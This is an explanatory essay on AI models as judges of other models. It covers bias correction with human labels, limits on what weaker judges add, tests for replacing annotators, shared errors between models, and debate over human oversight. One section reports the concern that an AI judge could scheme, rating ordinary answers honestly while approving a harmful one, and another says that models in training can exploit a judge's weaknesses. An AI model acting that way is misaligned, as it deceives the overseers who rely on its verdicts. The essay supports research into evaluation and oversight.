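The usual remedy is to correct the AI judge's estimate with a small number of human labels. Suppose a judge approves 84% of a model's 10,000 answers, and experts label a random 500 of them. On those 500, the judge approved 85% and the experts 81%. The judge's approval rate seems to be four points too high, so the corrected estimate is 80%.

This correction removes the bias, but its precision depends on the 500 human labels. Beyond a certain point, more AI verdicts don't help, because they can't show how far the judge is off. Dorner and colleagues work out the most that unlimited AI verdicts could add:

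value of each human label, compared with using no AI judge = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true marks on the model's answers. If ρ² were 0.5, half as many human labels would be enough. The researchers prove that no other unbiased method can do better when every answer is simply right or wrong, people label a random sample, and the method uses only the marks, not the content of the questions.

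Their main theorem is that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the model is right. An AI judge no more accurate than the model it judges can therefore at best halve the number of human labels needed.

Suppose a model makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 answers. A judge no more accurate than the model gives at least 200 wrong verdicts, each of which is either a mistake it missed or a right answer it rejected. If the judge catches 150 mistakes, it misses 50, so it must reject at least 150 right answers. Whatever number it catches, it rejects at least as many right answers, so when it marks an answer as wrong, the chance that the answer is wrong is at most 50%. The algebra shows that verdicts this unreliable can remove at most half the variance (the statistical uncertainty) in the estimate of the model's score.

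The maximum approaches two only as the model approaches perfection. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the same algebra gives a maximum of 1.6. In the table of four judges, 1,000 human labels would be worth about 1,360 with the AI whose errors are unrelated to the model's, about 1,120 with the AI that has some of the model's blind spots, and still 1,000 with the AI that has exactly the same blind spots.

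In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MMLU, the gain was often well below two and exceeded two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. With GPT-4 as the judge of chatbot conversations, the gain sometimes approached two but never reached it. Letting a judge give its confidence instead of just "right" or "wrong" raised the gain somewhat, but it stayed below two when the judge was weaker than the model it judged.

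The limit is much looser when the judge is better than the model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes, each human label could be worth up to four, and if it makes a tenth as many, up to 20. A company can save many labels when it uses its best model to test a small, cheap one, or when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. But the tests that matter most for safety are those of a company's newest model, and the company usually has no better model to use as the judge.

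The theorem applies equally to human judges who are less accurate than the model, such as hurried online workers, so it isn't an argument for human judges in general. It supports keeping the labels treated as ground truth, and for difficult work only experts may be able to supply those.

Many developers don't make the correction. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most systems either treat the AI judge's output as ground truth or rely on rough fixes, such as prompting it several times with different wording. Repetition can average out random errors, but the judge will usually repeat errors caused by a blind spot.

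### A test for replacing annotators

Researchers also use AI to label data for studies in medicine, psychology and social science, a job they would otherwise give to human annotators. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test of whether a model may take over. It needs at least three annotators and typically 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

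1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, see whether the AI or the left-out annotator agrees better with the remaining annotators. A tie counts for both.
3. Compare the share of items on which the AI did at least as well with the share on which the annotator did. The AI wins if its share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus a margin, which allows for the AI being cheaper.
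4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests.

The AI passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Whether the AI passes can depend on the choice of margin. Suppose that, on 100 items, the AI is closer to the others on 20, the left-out annotator is closer on 25, and they tie on 55. Counting ties for both, their shares are 75% and 80%. If the results were similar for every annotator, the AI would pass with a margin of 20 points and fail with a margin of 10. Calderon and colleagues use 20 points for experts, 15 for trained annotators and 10 for online workers, because experts cost the most. An AI can therefore pass while doing slightly worse than the people it replaces, and the allowance is largest for experts. This is a poor default for safety work, where experts are hired for their extra accuracy, though it may suit a researcher on a budget.

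They tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed when given suitable instructions. The exception was the set of chatbot conversations from MT-Bench, the benchmark that had helped make AI judges popular. Results also varied within a dataset. When models rated photographs of skin lesions, they passed on features involving colour but struggled with shape. When they rated emotional support for LGBTQ teenagers, all passed on sensitivity and all failed on four of the other nine qualities.

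*AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to projects in which different people label different items. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the AI's label, and checks whether agreement within the group has fallen by more than an allowed amount. About 100 items are often enough. On real data, the models passed in about half of the cases, and the result depended mainly on the task. This suggests that a researcher can't assume an AI judge that passed on one task will pass on a new one.

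Both tests treat the annotators' shared opinion as the standard. In Calderon and colleagues' test for categorical labels, the ideal judge always gives the majority's answer. An AI judge that was right where most annotators were wrong would lose marks. And because both tests measure agreement across all the items, an AI judge could pass and still score some models too high and others too low.

### Blind spots that models share

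Some studies have found that AI judges prefer their own answers, so public rankings that use an AI judge often leave the judge out of the ranking. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that this isn't enough, because judges also favour other models that make mistakes similar to their own.

Their measure of similarity compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given how accurate each is:

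similarity = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In the example with four judges, the model and each AI judge are right 80% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, the model and an AI judge would agree on 68% of the questions. The AI with some of the model's blind spots agrees with it on 84%, so their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. The full measure also accounts for the models' confidence and, on questions with several options, distinguishes giving the same wrong answer from giving different ones.

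Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark answers from 39 models to difficult questions, without an answer key. They used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure the models' true accuracy and their similarity to each judge. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked a small Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%, although the Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice questions and the Llama model 51%. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after adjustment for accuracy.

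*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same kind of bias. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. It underrated more accurate models because it couldn't recognise right answers that it didn't know.

The problem may get worse as models improve. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. But the study used multiple-choice questions and models from 2024 or earlier, so the trend may not have continued.

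Differences between models also help when one is used to train another. In the same paper, large models were trained on labels from smaller models already trained for the task. On average, the large models became more accurate than the smaller ones, and they improved most on tasks where the two had initially made different mistakes. So two models can complement each other much as a person and a model can, but less so if their mistakes are becoming more alike.

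Different types of AI judge can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster, on scoring work against written criteria. The two types agreed with each other more than with the human labels. When one of the decision models was confidently wrong, the language models made nearly all the same errors. Passing cases from one type to the other therefore improved accuracy only slightly.

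When AI judges share a disagreement with human labels, the judges aren't always wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* gives several possible reasons for the pattern, including disagreement among the human raters and unwritten conventions. Most of the apparent GPT-5.6 Sol errors that Agarwal and colleagues checked were due to wrong labels or ambiguous statements. If good models agree on the right answer to a mislabelled question, their agreement looks like a shared mistake. This could explain part of the trend that Goel and colleagues found.

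A large panel of AI judges does not solve the problem either. If nine equally accurate judges have errors with a correlation of 0.44 between each pair, their average verdict is only as precise as that of two independent judges. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a paper whose title, *Nine judges, two effective votes*, suggests that some real panels lose about this much precision.

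People seem to share fewer of a model's mistakes than another model would. In Shi and colleagues' safety-related tasks, people's majority vote was right on 37% of the items that Sonnet got wrong. A second model as accurate as Sonnet would be right on only about 26% of them if its errors were as correlated with Sonnet's as Gemini's were. People were slightly less accurate than Sonnet and missed most of its errors, but they were probably a better check on it than another model would have been.

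### What people can still do better

Jain and colleagues give three reasons to keep people involved even if AI judges become more accurate on average: people's remaining abilities, their authority over their own values, and the risk that an AI judge will deceive them.

The argument from abilities doesn't require people to be better than AI at any whole subject, because AI is uneven and may fail on particular questions within a subject where it usually does better. A model in training can also learn to exploit its judge's weaknesses, but fooling both a person and an AI should be harder if their weaknesses differ. Jain and colleagues also suggest that people may be harder to fool in general, but they didn't test this, and the people in their experiments were often misled by a model that wasn't trying to fool them.

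Evidence for this argument could disappear as AI improves. In the fact-checking estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, giving people the most uncertain cases added only 0.4 points of accuracy. People are also too slow to review everything a popular model writes, but they don't have to. They could label random samples, as the correction for biased judges requires, and review cases where an AI judge is likely to be wrong.

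### Who decides what people value

Greater accuracy wouldn't by itself answer the argument from values, because people's preferences help determine what counts as right. Jain and colleagues accept that an AI might become good at predicting how it should behave, even in situations unlike those it was trained on. But values change, and the researchers doubt that an AI could work out what people want in a completely new situation without asking them.

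A critic who debated this with Bridgers replied that people are not a reliable source either. Their answers depend on the wording of a question and on what they have recently read. Asking them to think harder may not help, since some people may regard their snap judgements as part of what they value. The critic would prefer that an AI learn an account of human values that allows for this inconsistency. If the AI could accurately predict what a committee of people would decide, the committee wouldn't need to meet. A real committee might even be easier to manipulate than a predicted one.

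Bridgers answered that someone would still have to check whether the predictions were accurate, which would require people's actual judgements. She agreed that people could be involved less often if the predictions proved good. She added that the DeepMind team doesn't think randomly chosen people are good at describing or applying their values. A better process might use people from different backgrounds and give them time to deliberate. An AI could then draft rules from their answers for them to review.

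Both sides accept that people are the source of information about human values, and the critic's proposal still needs real committee decisions to test its predictions. They disagree mostly about how often to consult people and which answers should count when people are inconsistent. An organisation could study part of this disagreement by having an AI predict a committee's decisions before the committee meets. This would show how well the AI predicts the decisions, but not whether the members would endorse them after more thought.

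Researchers who want to keep people involved also acknowledge human weaknesses. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list five: biased judgement that depends on context, disagreement over values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and too little expertise to check advanced work. They see these as problems for research to solve, since people's judgements enter at every stage of training a model to behave as intended. Replacing human raters with AI would hide some of these weaknesses without removing them, because an AI judge also learns from human judgements.

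### Judges that might deceive

An AI judge might also mislead people deliberately. Jain and colleagues warn that future models could scheme and sabotage the rating process, so people shouldn't fully trust AI judges without better ways to supervise them. A high score on past cases wouldn't remove this worry, because a judge could rate ordinary answers honestly and deliberately approve a harmful one when it mattered, with little change in its average accuracy.

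People can also lie, take bribes or sabotage their employer's work. Jain and colleagues reply that societies have long experience of deciding whom to trust and of guarding important systems against dishonest people. This argument is a good reason for caution while AI judges are new, but it weakens as experience with them grows. It also supports using people as judges only if they can detect deception. In the larger tests of 2026, dividing the work between people and AI did little to help detect lies.

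### Sampura Research

Sampura Research, a nonprofit founded in 2026, is betting that people can still improve on AI judges. Its founders are Rishub Jain, who led much of the DeepMind work, and Joshua Jacob, another former Google employee. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026), they want to keep people central to AI development, whereas the common practice is to use AI to oversee AI. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has given or pledged Sampura about $11 million.

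For its first six months, Sampura plans to focus on building better judges, which could be people, AI systems or a combination. It will publish a leaderboard comparing all three kinds. One possible design would ask a person for help when the AI is unsure. The founders hope such judges will later be used to train, test and monitor leading models.

Jain and Jacob argue that the field has neglected people partly for convenience. Researchers often replace human judges with a language model because this makes experiments faster and cheaper, and because many expect people to matter less as AI improves. Jain and Jacob partly share that expectation but think people will have useful strengths for many years. They also value human oversight as a layer of defence because, in their view, its failures are unrelated to those of AI judges. In Shi and colleagues' tasks, however, people's errors were partly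 correlated with a model's.

Critics doubt several parts of the plan:

- The gain may be too small. Some of Jain's colleagues at DeepMind were discouraged because people and AI together did only modestly better than AI alone.
- A general leaderboard may not show much about particular uses. Sarah Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, compares AI with medicines, which regulators test for a specific illness and dose.
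- For some of the planned topics, such as cultural bias or dependence on AI companions, reasonable people disagree about the right verdict. A leaderboard has to count one of them as correct.
- If researchers keep improving judges against a fixed set of tests, the judges may get better at the tests without getting better at oversight.
- Better judges could also help companies train more capable models, so they wouldn't benefit safety alone.

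The objection about small gains has the most evidence behind it. Two of Jain's own follow-up studies found no clear improvement over AI alone, although always choosing the better of the person's answer and the AI's would have done much better. Sampura has to find a practical way to get some of that gain. West's objection is easier to meet, because a leaderboard could report separate results for each use. The founders accept that AI alone may be the best judge of AI, and comparing all three kinds of judge on the same tasks is a reasonable way to find out. But if the leaderboard reports only average accuracy, it won't show which judges catch mistakes that the others miss.
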